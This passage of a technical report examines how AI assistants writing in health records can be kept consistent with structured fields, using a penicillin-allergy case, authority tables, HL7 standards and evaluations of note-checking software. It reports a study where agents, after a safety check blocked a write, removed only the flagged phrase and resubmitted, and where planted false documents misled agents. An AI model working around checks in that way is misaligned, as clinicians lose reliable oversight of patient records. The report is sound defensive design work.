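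MedGuard works only if the search can see the new entry and nobody else is writing. When the server briefly hid saved entries, all four models tested with MedGuard failed all 60 tasks. When a second program was writing similar entries, the best result mentioned was 60 successes in 120. The database should therefore run the check itself, as part of an operation that no other change can interrupt. The version number would then also stop a repeated update, since the first attempt would already have raised it. A new entry has no earlier version, so each proposal needs its own number, which the database accepts only once. Zhan and colleagues suggest moving in this direction but haven't tested it.

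### Ms Lind's allergy entry, twice

In the original story, the field is right and the 2019 note is out of date. In another version, an allergist gives Ms Lind a supervised dose of amoxicillin in May 2026, she has no reaction, and the allergist says so in a letter. Nobody updates the field. In both versions the assistant proposes the same change:

| | The note is wrong | The field is wrong |
|---|---|---|
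| Entry | Penicillins, version 3 | Penicillins, version 3 |
| Old status | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Proposed status | Refuted | Refuted |
| Evidence | 2019 note: "no known drug allergies" | Allergist's letter, May 2026 |
| Is the evidence later than the reaction? | No | Yes |
| Is it a test result or a specialist's letter? | No | Yes |
| Outcome | The software rejects the proposal | The doctor reads the letter and accepts |
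| Entry afterwards | Confirmed, version 3 | Refuted, version 4 |

If the assistant had cited last month's pasted copy of the 2019 sentence, the proposal would have passed the date check but failed the check on the type of evidence. If the assistant had invented a letter, the software would have found no such document. But if it had found a real letter and misread it, every check could have passed, and only the doctor could have caught the mistake.

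The draft order for amoxicillin should follow the same path, because a new order also changes a structured field. The checking program reads the allergy entry, finds the conflict and returns the draft to the assistant before the doctor sees it. The doctor can then consider an alternative from the start rather than click past a late alert.

In the version with the letter, marking the entry "refuted" is better than deleting it. *Penicillin Allergy Assessment and Skin Testing in the Outpatient Setting* recommends leaving a placeholder in the allergy section with the date and result of the test, so that nobody adds the allergy again. Some institutions also show an alert to anyone who tries.

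### Authority field by field

One permission for the whole record would be too coarse. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that sends messages. It is fine for the body of a message to come from outside text if the user chose the recipient, but dangerous if the recipient also comes from outside text. A rule that allows or forbids the whole message can't separate these cases. Similarly, the drug in a prescription may come from what the doctor has just decided, while the dose comes from an old note.

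The clinic therefore needs a table that says who has authority over each field. Ms Lind's clinic might use this one:

| Field | Who may change it | Evidence a proposal needs | While a conflict is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy, new entry | Any clinician | The patient's account or an observed reaction | Treat the allergy as real and mark it unconfirmed |
| Allergy, removal or downgrade | An allergist, or a doctor with a test result | A test or a tolerated dose, later than the reaction | Keep the allergy and show the contrary evidence beside it |
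| Prescribed drug and dose | The prescriber | The prescriber's stated decision | The pharmacist asks before dispensing |
| What the patient really takes | A clinician or pharmacist who has asked | A recent conversation | Show both versions with their dates |
| Doses given by staff | The person who gave the dose | A scan or signed entry | Ask that person before the next dose |
| Diagnosis | The treating doctor | An examination or test result | Show both and keep the disputed code off the bill |
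| Laboratory result | The laboratory | A corrected report | Use the field and ask the laboratory |
| Consent to recording | The staff member who asked | The patient's answer | Assume there is no consent |

The assistant is not listed in the second column. It may propose a change in any row, but for a laboratory result this means reporting a suspected error.

The last column matters because somebody may have to treat the patient before anyone settles the conflict. The interim value should be the one that would do the least harm if wrong, which isn't always the value in the field. If either source says Ms Lind is allergic to penicillin, the doctor can usually choose another antibiotic for a few days. Assuming an allergy is less safe when there is no good alternative, as with aspirin during a heart attack, so a doctor must be able to overrule even this rule openly.

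Allergies get two rows because mistakes in the two directions have different consequences. Many clinics would have to tighten their practice to follow these rows, since several members of the healthcare team can often edit the allergy list. Other clinics would have to redesign a field first. A family doctor quoted in *What are patients' and healthcare professionals' views on managing penicillin allergy?*, a synthesis of interview studies, complains that one field holds intolerances, contraindications and allergies, so "many registrations are mixed up". A nurse may reasonably have authority to record that a tablet upset someone's stomach, but perhaps not to decide whether that was an allergy.

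A hospital would also need to adjust the table to its own data because the accuracy of each field varies so much. The rows above are based on reasoning about who is in a position to know, and no experiment has compared them with another arrangement.

### How much the checks catch

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of the checking step. Six AI agents, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, wrote entries into a simulated radiology system, recording facts such as which lung had collapsed or whether anyone had told the ward about a finding. The researchers wrote 48 cases, then made second versions of 43 by planting a plausible falsehood in an outside document, such as a transfer letter that named the wrong lung.

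Each agent worked through all 91 versions under three levels of protection:

| Protection | Tasks with a high-severity error |
|---|---|
| Basic permissions and format checks | 19.4% |
| The same, plus 11 fixed rules | 16.7% |
| The same, plus a language model that checks each write | 13.2% |

The drop with the rules alone was small enough to be chance (2.8 points, with a confidence interval from a drop of 6.1 to a rise of 0.5). The rules and the checking model together cut errors by about a third. These averages come from an exploratory analysis, and the effects on individual agents were too uncertain to compare.

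Fixed rules eliminated violations in the study by Hong and colleagues but barely reduced errors in the study by Eminovic and colleagues. Hong and colleagues counted breaches of the rules their checks enforced, whereas Eminovic and colleagues counted false or unsupported statements, many of which broke no rule. Agents opened the misleading document in 83% of the tasks that had one, whether or not they then made a serious error, and 58% of the seriously wrong statements they wrote in those tasks cited it. A rule requiring a genuine source would not have blocked those statements.

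In 24% of the tasks where the software correctly blocked a write, a high-severity error still remained at the end. Sometimes the agent deleted only the phrase that had triggered the block and resubmitted the rest. A more capable checking model didn't help the two agents the researchers tried it with, perhaps because the false statements looked well supported.

No person approved the entries in either study, so the results describe only part of the proposed path. The evidence for each part is uneven:

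| Part of the path | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Read-only access | Ordinary database permissions enforce it; nobody seems to have measured its effect on silent overrides |
| Fixed checks | Experiments with AI agents: Hong and colleagues for rule-breaking, Eminovic and colleagues for false statements |
| A second model as checker | One simulation, with a modest benefit |
| Detecting whether a write succeeded | Experiments by Zhan and colleagues, from outside the database only |
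| Comparing the old value before committing | Long-standing database practice; argument alone for AI proposals |
| A person who accepts or rejects each proposal | Argument, and indirect evidence from studies of AI drafts |
| Field-by-field authority | Argument alone |

### Objections

Checks take time, and many of them interrupt work unnecessarily. In the radiology test with both layers, 404 of the 595 blocks were unnecessary, or about three for every four tasks. The agents revised their entries and tried again, and they completed no fewer tasks, but a busy doctor would be less patient. Some of the unnecessary blocks are avoidable. When only the fixed rules were active, half of them came from a single rule that refused any claim about status for which the researchers hadn't written a check.

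The delay also affects mainly the assistant, since a doctor who learns of a new reaction can still enter it at once. Removing an allergy from the record can take much longer if the clinic requires a specialist's approval, because family doctors in the interview studies describe long waiting lists for allergists. That is a reason to let an ordinary doctor approve a removal when a test result already exists.

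A second worry is that doctors will approve proposals without reading them, as they do with drafts. A proposal is plausibly easier to judge than a full note, because it shows one old value, one new value and the sentence that supports the change, but nobody seems to have tested this. Separation of duty also means little if the doctor's only information comes from the assistant. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), a design that draws on both Biba and Clark and Wilson, raises the authority of a stored statement only when at least two independent parties support it through separate channels. By that standard, a doctor counts as a second party if they have read the allergist's letter, but not if they have read only the assistant's summary of it. Eleven copies of the 2019 note would count as one party at most.

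Stricter control could also make errors harder to correct, and errors already persist without it. *Reconciliation of health records following penicillin allergy testing of hospitalized patients* followed 146 patients, 144 of whom turned out not to be allergic. Authorized staff correctly ordered updates to the allergy status in 145 charts, but the system did not carry out every order, and the electronic record still listed 32 of the patients with negative tests as allergic.

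Of the 60 patients who later returned to hospital, 20 still had the allergy label, although only one patient had tested positive. Fourteen of the 20 needed antibiotics, and 12 of those received a drug from the penicillin family anyway. The doctors were probably right to ignore the field, but routinely ignoring it would be dangerous for a patient like the original Ms Lind.

An assistant could reduce this problem by looking for such cases and proposing the overdue changes. *Reconciling Allergy Information in the Electronic Health Record After a Drug Challenge* (Lo, Varghese and colleagues, 2022) describes using language-processing software to address the same mismatch between allergy lists and the results of supervised test doses. Each proposal needs a named person to answer it and a deadline, after which it goes to someone else, because the field stays wrong if nobody answers.

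Prose may influence people without changing any data, and controls on the write path can't prevent that. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) turned written policies into automatic controls for agents in MedAgentBench, and had the same limit. The controls could block an agent's attempt to write to the record, but not anything it merely said. Ms Lind's clinic could likewise adopt every rule above and still show her doctor the misleading summary. To prevent that, the clinic has to control how the allergy sentence gets into the summary.

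## Tying sentences to fields: generated text and document standards

The simplest way to control the allergy sentence in Ms Lind's summary is to have ordinary software, not the model, produce it from the allergy field, where her clinic already stores the answer.

### A sentence as a view

Databases have long offered views, which are displays computed from stored data. The database keeps the query rather than the result and runs it again whenever someone opens the view, so there is no second copy of the data that could disagree with the first. If a nurse changes an entry at 10:00, anyone who opens the view at 10:01 sees the new value.

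A sentence can be a view too. "Allergies: penicillins (confirmed, high risk, anaphylaxis in 2022)" contains only information from the allergy entry, so a program can assemble it from the entry each time. This suggests that AI assistants should use a program to assemble any sentence that states a field's value and have the model write only the rest.

Some databases store the results of a view to save time, but the stored copy can go out of date between refreshes. A summary that an assistant prepares overnight for the next morning's patients can go out of date in the same way. The software should therefore fill in the allergy line when the doctor opens the summary, even if the rest of the text was written the night before.

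### Three ways to write the allergy line

Ms Lind's clinic could produce the line in any of these ways:

| Design | What the model writes | What the doctor reads |
|---|---|---|
| Free composition | No known drug allergies. | No known drug allergies. |
| Citation to the field | No known drug allergies. [allergy list] | The same sentence, with a link to the allergy list |
| Slot | Allergies: {{allergy_list}} | Allergies: penicillins (confirmed, high risk, anaphylaxis in 2022) |

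When a model composes text freely, the main safeguard is the prompt. *EHRSummarizer* (2026), a design for software that summarises health records, instructs the model to summarise only information present in the data it receives. This discourages invention, but if the data include Ms Lind's old notes, the model can repeat the 2019 sentence and still follow the instruction. The design mentions linking each statement to its supporting data only as a possible later addition.

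Citations let the doctor check a sentence against its source, but they don't ensure that the two match. Ye and colleagues report that, in automated audits, models often cited medical papers that did not fully support the models' claims. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, argues that a citation can mislead, because readers tend to assume that a cited number matches the source. He mentions an experiment in which a model given an altered drug dose sometimes "corrected" it to a different value.

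Solatorio, who works at the World Bank, proposes adding a check to the citation. The model must attach to each number an identifier that points to a stored value with its unit and date. The display program then compares the number with the stored value and adds a "verified" mark only if they match. The model can't fake the mark by writing a tick, because the display program ignores anything in the text that looks like one. The system's operator decides how close a match has to be. For example, economic growth of 5.7% may reasonably appear as 6%, but a dose should match exactly.

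Solatorio proves that under these rules a number can get the mark only if it matches a stored value. But if the model omits the identifier, the number still appears without the mark, and a busy doctor may not notice that the mark is missing. The method also covers only numbers, so a clinic would have to extend it to codes to cover a statement like "No known drug allergies."

Slots go further, because the model never writes the value. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write texts with field names in place of values, and a small program then filled in the values. In summaries of 20 basketball games, more than 99.5% of the references pointed to the right field. For comparison, the researchers searched the data for values that matched those in finished text. This found the right field less than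 half the time, since many fields in a basketball table contain the same number.

At GPT-4's error rate, about 9% of chart summaries with 20 slots would contain at least one wrong reference. Newer models probably do better. The clinic needn't rely on the model for allergies, since the software can put the allergy line at the top of every summary itself.

A slot can also fail to fill. In some of the experiments, up to 4% of the texts contained the word "undefined" in place of a value. When an allergy slot fails to fill, a clinic's software should print "Allergy list unavailable" rather than leave a blank.

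Slots seem to help readers work faster but not more accurately. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues asked 60 people to judge whether basketball summaries were correct, and some summaries had one slot pointing to a wrong but similar number. People who could hover over a number to see its source decided 20% faster, but they were no better at spotting the errors. So a clinic can't count on its doctors to notice a slot that points to the wrong field.

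### What Duke changed

Duke's chart summariser, Scout, cites a source for every claim. Yeh and colleagues describe two defects that Scout's developers found in spring 2026, both relevant to the choice of design.

In April, clinicians testing a discharge summary task noticed that the model occasionally misread doses described in prose and added them up incorrectly. The results looked plausible, and only people familiar with clinical documentation could see the mistake. The developers caught the problem before any affected text entered a patient's chart. They told the model to copy medication information word for word and never to calculate doses, and later extended the rule to all users.

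With slots, a model could write a formula instead of a total and leave the arithmetic to software. That would not have fixed this defect, because the model had misread the doses and the software would have added up the wrong numbers. A structured dose field avoids the misreading, but a program can't compute reliably from prose it first has to interpret.

In May, the developers found that part of Scout could fail after it had begun to return evidence. Scout checked for evidence too early to detect such a failure, so it could in principle have produced an answer without supporting evidence. They moved the check to just before the final answer. Solatorio puts his check at the last step for a similar reason. The software compares the value the reader is about to see, regardless of what goes wrong earlier.

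### A true value in a false sentence

Even a slot that always fills correctly leaves problems open:

| Problem | Free composition | Citation to the field | Slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model invents a value or takes it from an old note | Possible | Possible, but the reader can check | Prevented inside the slot |
| The text refers to the wrong field | Doesn't arise | Possible | Possible, unless software places the slot |
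| The wording around a correct value is false | Possible | Possible | Prevented only if the slot holds the whole sentence |
| Another sentence implies something different | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| The field itself is wrong | The text may be right by luck | The reader may trust the wrong value more | The text repeats the error every time |
| The field changes after someone signs the note | The text goes stale | The text goes stale, but the link may lead to the new value | Depends on what the software stores at signing |

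The main weakness of small slots is that a model can write false text around them. It could write "Her allergy to {{substance}} has resolved" or "Her mother is allergic to {{substance}}". Software would correctly fill in "penicillins" both times, but both sentences would be false. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that the text around a correct reference may still be wrong.

The remedy is to enlarge the slot so that it holds the whole statement, including the status, severity and date. This brings back the fixed templates that programmers wrote before language models. Such templates can rule out invented content, but people have to write one for every kind of statement. The results also sound robotic, though that matters little for an allergy line.

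The model still writes the other sentences, and one of them could contradict the allergy line by implication, for example by saying that the patient took amoxicillin without trouble. Catching that takes software that can interpret prose.

Slots also repeat any errors in their fields. Every new summary for the man whose record contained his wife's hysterectomy would have listed the operation. The slot should print the entry's verification status and date, and show whether a proposed change is pending. Most of what notes contain has no matching code, as the Dutch records showed, so the model will still write most of a summary itself.

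### What happens at signing

A slot that keeps updating forever would falsify old notes. If Ms Lind's 2019 note had contained one, the slot would have changed in 2022 to read "penicillins, anaphylaxis", as if the doctor in 2019 had known about a reaction that happened three years later. If that doctor had prescribed a penicillin, the note would make a reasonable decision look negligent.

When someone signs a note, the software should therefore freeze the text and store the time and the version number of the allergy entry it was based on. The frozen text can still become outdated, but a program can detect this by comparing the stored version number with the current one. If the note used version 1 and the entry is now at version 3, anyone who opens the note could see "The allergy list has changed since this note". When someone pastes the sentence elsewhere, the software should copy the version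 number with it, so that a program can still check whether the entry has changed. Marking the text as copied would show only that it is old.

This works only for sentences that came from a slot. The real 2019 sentence was typed by hand, so a program would have to work out what it refers to before it could compare anything.

### Editing a view

Some doctors editing a draft will change a sentence that came from a field. This raises the question of what should happen to the stored data, which database researchers call the view-update problem.

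Foster, Greenwald and colleagues (2007), in *Combinators for Bi-Directional Tree Transformations*, treat it as a matter of pairing two functions. The function get computes the view from the stored source s. The function put takes an edited view v and the old source, and returns a new source. A well-behaved pair obeys two round-trip laws:

- put(get(s), s) = s. If nobody edits the view, saving it leaves the source unchanged.
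- get(put(v, s)) = v. After an edit is saved, the recomputed view is exactly what the user left.

Take an allergy entry with a substance, a severity and a year, and a view that omits the year:

1. The source is s = (penicillins, high, 2022), so get(s) = (penicillins, high).
2. A doctor changes the severity, which gives v = (penicillins, low).
3. Saving gives put(v, s) = (penicillins, low, 2022). The year comes from the old source.
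4. Computing the view again gives (penicillins, low), as the second law requires.

Either law is easy to break by accident. If put always replaced the year with the current one, saving an untouched note in 2026 would change the entry to (penicillins, high, 2026). That breaks the first law and resembles what copying does to old statements. If the doctor could add "patient unsure" to the view but the source had nowhere to store it, the remark would vanish at the next refresh, which breaks the second law.

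*Retentive Lenses* (2020) points out that only when the whole view is unchanged do the laws guarantee that hidden data will survive. In the example, a program could therefore erase the year whenever someone edited the severity and still satisfy both laws. A clinic must also require that an edit to one part leaves the other parts unchanged.

The second law is too strict in another respect. *Lenses for Partially-Specified States (Extended Version)* (2026) gives the example of a source that holds the number 5 and displays it twice, as (5, 5). A user changes the first number to 7 and doesn't care about the second. The source should become 7 and the view (7, 7), but the user left (7, 5), so the law fails. It would fail in the same way if a note stated Ms Lind's allergy under "Allergies" and again in the plan, and a user changed only one of them.

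Foster and colleagues also discuss an optional third law, under which two edits in a row have the same effect as the second alone. A version number that rises with each change breaks this law. This is an advantage for an allergy entry, because the clinic wants evidence that both edits happened.

### Why prose can't obey the laws

According to Packt's *Updatable views*, PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, automatically accepts edits to a view only if the view draws on a single table or another updatable view and its columns correspond directly to stored columns, with no functions or calculations in between. A summary written by a language model is very far from meeting these conditions.

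The second law shows why more clever software won't solve the problem. Consider two edits with the same meaning:

- v₁ = "She is allergic to penicillins."
- v₂ = "She has a penicillin allergy."

Under the law, get(put(v₁, s)) = v₁ and get(put(v₂, s)) = v₂. If v₁ and v₂ are different wordings, put(v₁, s) and put(v₂, s) must also differ, so the source would need a separate state for every possible wording. Foster and colleagues prove this for views in general. An allergy entry has one code for penicillins, so it can't satisfy the law.

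A programmer could get around this by storing the wording next to the code. But the record would then contain the fact in two places again, and nothing would keep the copies in agreement.

Prose can also break the first law. A model that writes the sentence may word it differently each time, so get(s) has no fixed value. A model that reads the sentence back may lose detail. If the summary said "serious reaction to penicillin", saving it unedited could replace the code for anaphylaxis with a vaguer one.

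Edits also leave the writer's intention unclear, even in tidy data. In an example from Foster and colleagues, an address book stores phone numbers and web addresses, but the view shows only names and phone numbers. A user changes Pat's number, deletes Chris and adds Jo. The program keeps Pat's web address, removes Chris's whole entry and gives Jo a default web address.

Those choices suit an address book. But in a medical record, a doctor who deletes the allergy line to shorten a note about a sprained ankle would erase the allergy from the chart. Typing "reacts to latex" would create an entry with a default severity that nobody chose. Many versions of put are compatible with the same get, so somebody has to decide which one matches the user's intent.

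So when someone edits the prose, the software should propose a change to the record instead of making it. When the doctor types "reacts to latex", the software can suggest a new entry with the severity left blank for her to fill in. When she deletes the allergy line, the safest default is to leave the field alone. A structured control in the note, such as a severity menu connected directly to the field, can satisfy the two laws, and a doctor with the right authority can change the value there. *Blockchain-based Bidirectional Updates on Fine-grained Medical Data* (2019) applies the two laws to medical data that several parties share.

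### A standard that gives authority to the text

So far the field has been the original and the sentence a copy. HL7, the standards organisation, made nearly the opposite choice for documents that one institution sends to another. HL7's *Clinical Document Architecture* (CDA) is a format for such documents. Each section can hold a block of narrative for people and coded entries for software, and the rules for the two differ:

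| | Narrative | Coded entries |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Must include everything the signer attests to, even if the entries repeat it | Need not code everything in the narrative |
| Recipient | Must be able to display it | Need not interpret all of them |
| Signature | Covers it | May not cover extra data meant only for machines |

HL7's reasons are mostly practical. Recipients have software of varying quality, and all of them should be able to read the document in an ordinary web browser. The information also has to remain usable for a long time. A small practice whose software can't process any of the codes still gets the complete note. Another reason to tie the signature to the text is that a doctor can vouch only for what was on the screen, and few doctors inspect the codes underneath.

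The standard establishes which part a clinician has attested to, but this doesn't imply that the narrative is more accurate. It covers only document exchange, so it doesn't determine what a clinic's own allergy check should read.

Still, it is a good reason to reject the claim that fields should always rule. The better source depends on the question:

| Question | Source with authority |
|---|---|
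| What should today's allergy check act on? | The clinic's allergy field |
| What did Ms Lind's doctor state in 2019? | The signed note |
| What did another hospital report, if its text and codes disagree? | The signed text, which a person should review before anyone changes the clinic's field |

The last row matters for software that imports records. If a letter says "tolerated amoxicillin under supervision" but its coded entry still lists a confirmed penicillin allergy, a program that reads only codes will import the allergy, even though the signature may not cover that entry.

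HL7 acknowledges that software can't detect some conflicts between a document's narrative and its coded data. If a doctor records an "outside diagnosis" in the narrative but forgets to change the coded information about who supplied it, the codes will identify the wrong source. For some such errors, HL7 writes, "there is no recovery other than human review".

CDA also requires a way to record whether a person or program derived the codes from the text, or software generated the text from the codes. HL7's *Consolidated CDA Release 2.1 StructureDefinition Publication* lets a coded entry link to the exact words it represents. These links help when the text and codes conflict. If a program extracted an allergy code from a sentence and the two now disagree, the program may have misread the sentence, or someone may have since corrected the code.

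Signed text is the clearest case of the staleness problem. HL7 says an outdated document would ideally point to its replacement, but nobody can guarantee this once copies have been distributed. A reader who opens a copy outside a document management system can't know whether a newer version exists.

### How FHIR flags its narrative

FHIR is the HL7 standard that defines the allergy entry described at the start of this report. It calls each such entry a resource, and most resources can carry a block of readable text. A flag must state how the text relates to the data. HL7 defines four values:

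| Flag | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Generated | The text comes entirely from the resource's core data |
| Extensions | The text comes entirely from the data, including some added fields |
| Additional | The text may contain information that is not in the structured data |
| Empty | There is no readable text |

The word "generated" is confusing here because it doesn't refer to generative AI. Text that a template prints from the allergy entry qualifies as "generated", but a language model's paraphrase qualifies only if it adds nothing, which the flag doesn't prove. Clinics would be wise to flag model-written text as "additional" unless software filled in every fact. That flag also has limited use, because HL7 says software can't find the extra information, so a person has to look for it.

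HL7's *FHIR Extensions Pack* contains a partial answer, still in trial use. It lets checking software require that individual parts of the text be marked as boilerplate, generated, drawn from extensions or additional. A program could then tell whether a sentence came from a slot or someone composed it.

HL7's rules require the text to be safe to display without the structured data. People may see only the text, so the data should not generally contain anything important to them that the text omits. If Ms Lind's entry listed anaphylaxis but its text said only "penicillin allergy", the entry would arguably break this rule. A resource may also contain little besides text, which suits records from old systems but leaves an allergy check with no structured data to match.

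The standard also addresses stale text. A prescription's text may summarise the patient and the drug, but their own entries can change later without the prescription being updated. HL7 therefore advises limiting how much text a resource takes from other resources.

The rules for FHIR documents, which a sender assembles from resources, are close to those of CDA. HL7 describes the document as a frozen copy and defines its "attested content" as the part presented to readers, so resources the reader doesn't see are not attested. Both standards thus separate fixed, signed documents from live data that change.

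### Labels for AI-written content

None of these flags shows whether a model wrote the text. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide still under development, adds two ways to record this. One is a short label, AIAST, for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". The other is a Provenance resource, which can record the model and its version, the prompt, the patient data the model received and any person who checked the result.

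In July 2026, the HL7 working version strongly recommended labels but did not require them, because they "may have adverse effects" in some cases. By November, every resource that AI had influenced had to carry the label. The label's meaning had also widened, from AI having produced or altered the whole resource to AI having influenced at least part of it.

Software can easily check a mandatory label, but the label doesn't show how much of the resource the model wrote or whether a clinician reviewed it. A doctor's note with one AI-corrected phrase would carry the same label as a summary written entirely by AI. If assistants draft most notes, the label will become as uninformative as Biba's corruption levels.

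Labels can also apply to individual elements, such as a single diagnosis code, and HL7's examples include a Provenance record for one AI-written text element in a procedure. But FHIR doesn't allow such extensions inside the formatted text of a narrative, so a label can cover a block of narrative but not a single AI-written sentence within it.

Provenance would be far more useful in Ms Lind's case. Her doctor already knows that an AI assistant wrote the summary, but a list of the assistant's inputs might show that it had read the 2019 note and never opened the allergy entry. A program could then have stopped the allergy sentence before she saw it. But the guide makes Provenance optional, so a missing record proves nothing. Even a complete record would not rule out the error, because the model could have read both the entry and the note and still followed the note.

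## Tests of software that checks notes against fields

People or language models write most sentences in a record without using slots, so a program that checks these sentences against the fields must first identify the claims in each one. Researchers have built several such programs and tested them on real hospital records.

### From a sentence to a label

Suppose a note about Ms Lind from June 2026 contains the sentence "We raised her ramipril to 10 mg in March." To check it, a program has to:

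1. Find the claim, which is that her dose of ramipril became 10 mg.
2. Fix the time. The note's date shows that "March" means March 2026.
3. Find the matching field, which is the dose on her prescription from that month. The prescription may list the drug under a brand name.
4. Compare the two. The field contains 5 mg.
5. Label the result as a conflict.

To find the claims, the software breaks each complex statement into single facts, which *FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) calls fact decomposition. This is harder than it looks, because the software can produce facts that nobody asserted. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a summary that listed several tests and then several diseases for which the tests had found no evidence. From this, a language model extracted the claim that an ultrasound of the heart had shown no infection around the eyes.

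Matching notes to record entries by time requires explicit rules. In *EHRCon*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2024) required an exact match if the note gave an exact date. For a phrase such as "shortly after discharge", they accepted entries from the day before to the day after. If a discharge summary gave no time, they accepted any entry from that hospital stay.

The label matters because different results need different responses. If the field contains 5 mg and the note gives another dose, someone should find out which is right. If Ms Lind's record contains no ramipril prescription, another clinic may have prescribed it, and the note may be the only evidence that she takes it. The checker in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) labels every claim "supported" or "not supported", so both cases would be labelled "not supported".

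Even a clear conflict between notes and measurements can have several causes. In *From Sentiment to Signal*, Martin-Loeches and Cai (2026) propose software that would compare how ill an intensive care patient seems from the notes with how ill the measurements suggest the patient is. They list five possible explanations for measurements that look worse than the notes. Staff may have missed the deterioration, or noticed it without writing it down. The note may be late or copied, or a measurement or the software may be wrong. They want the software to show these possibilities and let a clinician decide which one applies.

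### Two sets of hand-checked notes

EHRCon was the first public test of this task for a whole hospital database. Its notes come from MIMIC-III, which holds records of intensive care patients at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Annotators compared 4,101 items in 105 notes with 13 database tables and labelled 1,168 of the items inconsistent. Kwon and colleagues avoided the usual labels "supported" and "refuted" because those labels imply that one source is correct, when either the note or the table could be wrong.

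The annotators mainly checked numbers and simple events, such as whether a patient had received a drug. They left phrases like "BP was stable" out of the main test because a database can represent stable blood pressure in many ways.

*Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) added such phrases in a second dataset, EHR-ReasonCon. To check the word "anemia", for example, an annotator had to look up the patient's haemoglobin and decide whether it was low enough. The dataset also has 105 notes from MIMIC-III, but 8,042 items and 14 tables. Two annotators worked on each note independently and then settled their differences.

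In total, 2,195 items (27%) were labelled inconsistent. The share was 42% in discharge summaries, which cover a whole hospital stay, and about 16% in physicians' and nurses' notes.

In 48.7% of the cases counted as inconsistent, the tables had no entry to support the claim. The other 51.3% had an entry that differed in some detail, so about 1,130 items, or 14% of the total, conflicted with the record. Half of the conflicting details were times, and 30.5% were values such as doses and test results.

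Many conflicts about times are probably harmless. In EHRCon, about a third of all inconsistencies were times that differed by exactly one hour, and the researchers suspect that the record software caused some of these differences.

### What the best checker scored

The 2024 study also introduced a checker, CheckEHR, in which a language model works through eight stages, ending with writing a database query. The 2026 study introduced EHR-Inspector, which works more like the annotators. It divides the note into topics, works out the dates, picks out the items and discards any about future plans or the past. It then uses a set of tools to search the tables, and can search again if the first result is inconclusive.

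These are the results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, under a lenient scoring rule that accepts any clinically reasonable match:

| Type of note | CheckEHR recall | CheckEHR precision | EHR-Inspector recall | EHR-Inspector precision | Share of items truly consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 48.8% | 65.1% | 77.4% | 71.7% | 58% |
| Physicians' notes | 28.1% | 35.9% | 79.6% | 71.8% | 84% |
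| Nurses' notes | 38.1% | 64.5% | 72.5% | 71.6% | 83% |

EHR-Inspector did much better than CheckEHR, especially on physicians' notes. When its answers had to match the annotators' exactly, its recall was 65% to 73% and its precision was 63% to 66%.

But these scores don't measure the share of conflicts that EHR-Inspector caught. Recall here is the share of all items in a note that the software found and labelled correctly, and precision is the share of the items it reported that had the correct label. Both count a correctly labelled consistent item as much as a caught conflict. A program that found every item and labelled them all consistent would catch no conflicts, yet it would score about 84% on physicians' notes, higher than EHR-Inspector. Such a program would be hard to build because finding every item is difficult, but a hospital still can't use the scores to predict how many conflicts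 EHR-Inspector would miss.

Kwon and colleagues examined 100 errors from each of the four models they tested. For every model, the most common error was stopping the search before finding enough evidence. In a hospital, the software could wrongly report that the record has no entry for a drug because it never opened the table containing that entry. Giving the model more tools may not help. When the researchers removed the tools for looking up the names of database items, the combined score rose slightly, from 74.8% to 76.0%. People needed these tools to narrow their search, but the tools may have led the model to settle on an answer too soon.

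The records are at least 14 years old, and all come from intensive care at one hospital. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an inexpensive model from 2025, and the best models of late 2026 would probably do better. However, MIMIC-III is public, and the model may have learned its layout in training. When the researchers gave the tables and columns unfamiliar names, the combined score fell from 74.4% to 69.7%.

The test also does not cover Ms Lind's problem. None of the 14 tables is a dedicated allergy list, and software that discards past events might discard a sentence about her reaction in 2022.

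### When the reference is also prose

VeriFact, built by Chung and colleagues at Stanford, checks AI-written summaries of a hospital stay. It splits the summary into statements and, for each statement, retrieves up to 50 relevant facts from the patient's other notes. A language model then decides whether the facts support the statement, fail to support it or don't address it.

*MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), the updated version of the dataset, has 13,070 statements about 100 patients. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority label became the reference. Fox and colleagues cite published results showing that the best version of VeriFact agreed with the clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in AI-written summaries. Clinicians agreed with each other on at most 88.5%.

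This doesn't quite mean that the software is better than a clinician. A majority vote removes some individual mistakes, so a single clinician would also agree with it more often than with another clinician. Most statements in the AI-written summaries were also supported, which made them easy to judge. In the preprint, agreement between clinicians was only 34% on single claims in AI-written summaries that at least one clinician had labelled "not supported". The reference labels are therefore least certain for unsupported statements, which are the ones a hospital most wants to catch.

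VeriFact would probably also approve "No known drug allergies", the sentence that misled Ms Lind's doctor. It compares a summary with notes, not fields, and the 2019 note and every pasted copy support that sentence. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that VeriFact treats whatever the notes contain as true, including old errors that someone has since corrected. Giving the judging model dates might not help either. The results were much the same whether it saw dates or relevance scores, which led the researchers to suspect that it made little use of information about time.

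Comparing a note with other text is useful for finding invented details, such as a diagnosis that appears nowhere in the chart, but to find a silent override, software has to check the note against the field itself.

### Why omissions are harder to find

Unlike a false statement, an omission leaves no text for a checker to look up, so the checker must first identify a fact the note should contain and then check whether it is there.

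Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) compared how well a language model detects omissions and other errors in notes in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion paper to their audit of three scribes. They built pairs of notes that differed by one error. In 293 pairs, the flawed note lacked a fact from the consultation, and in 202 it contained an added or altered statement. The model judged each note against the transcript under eight designs that varied the instructions, the form of the answer and the number of attempts.

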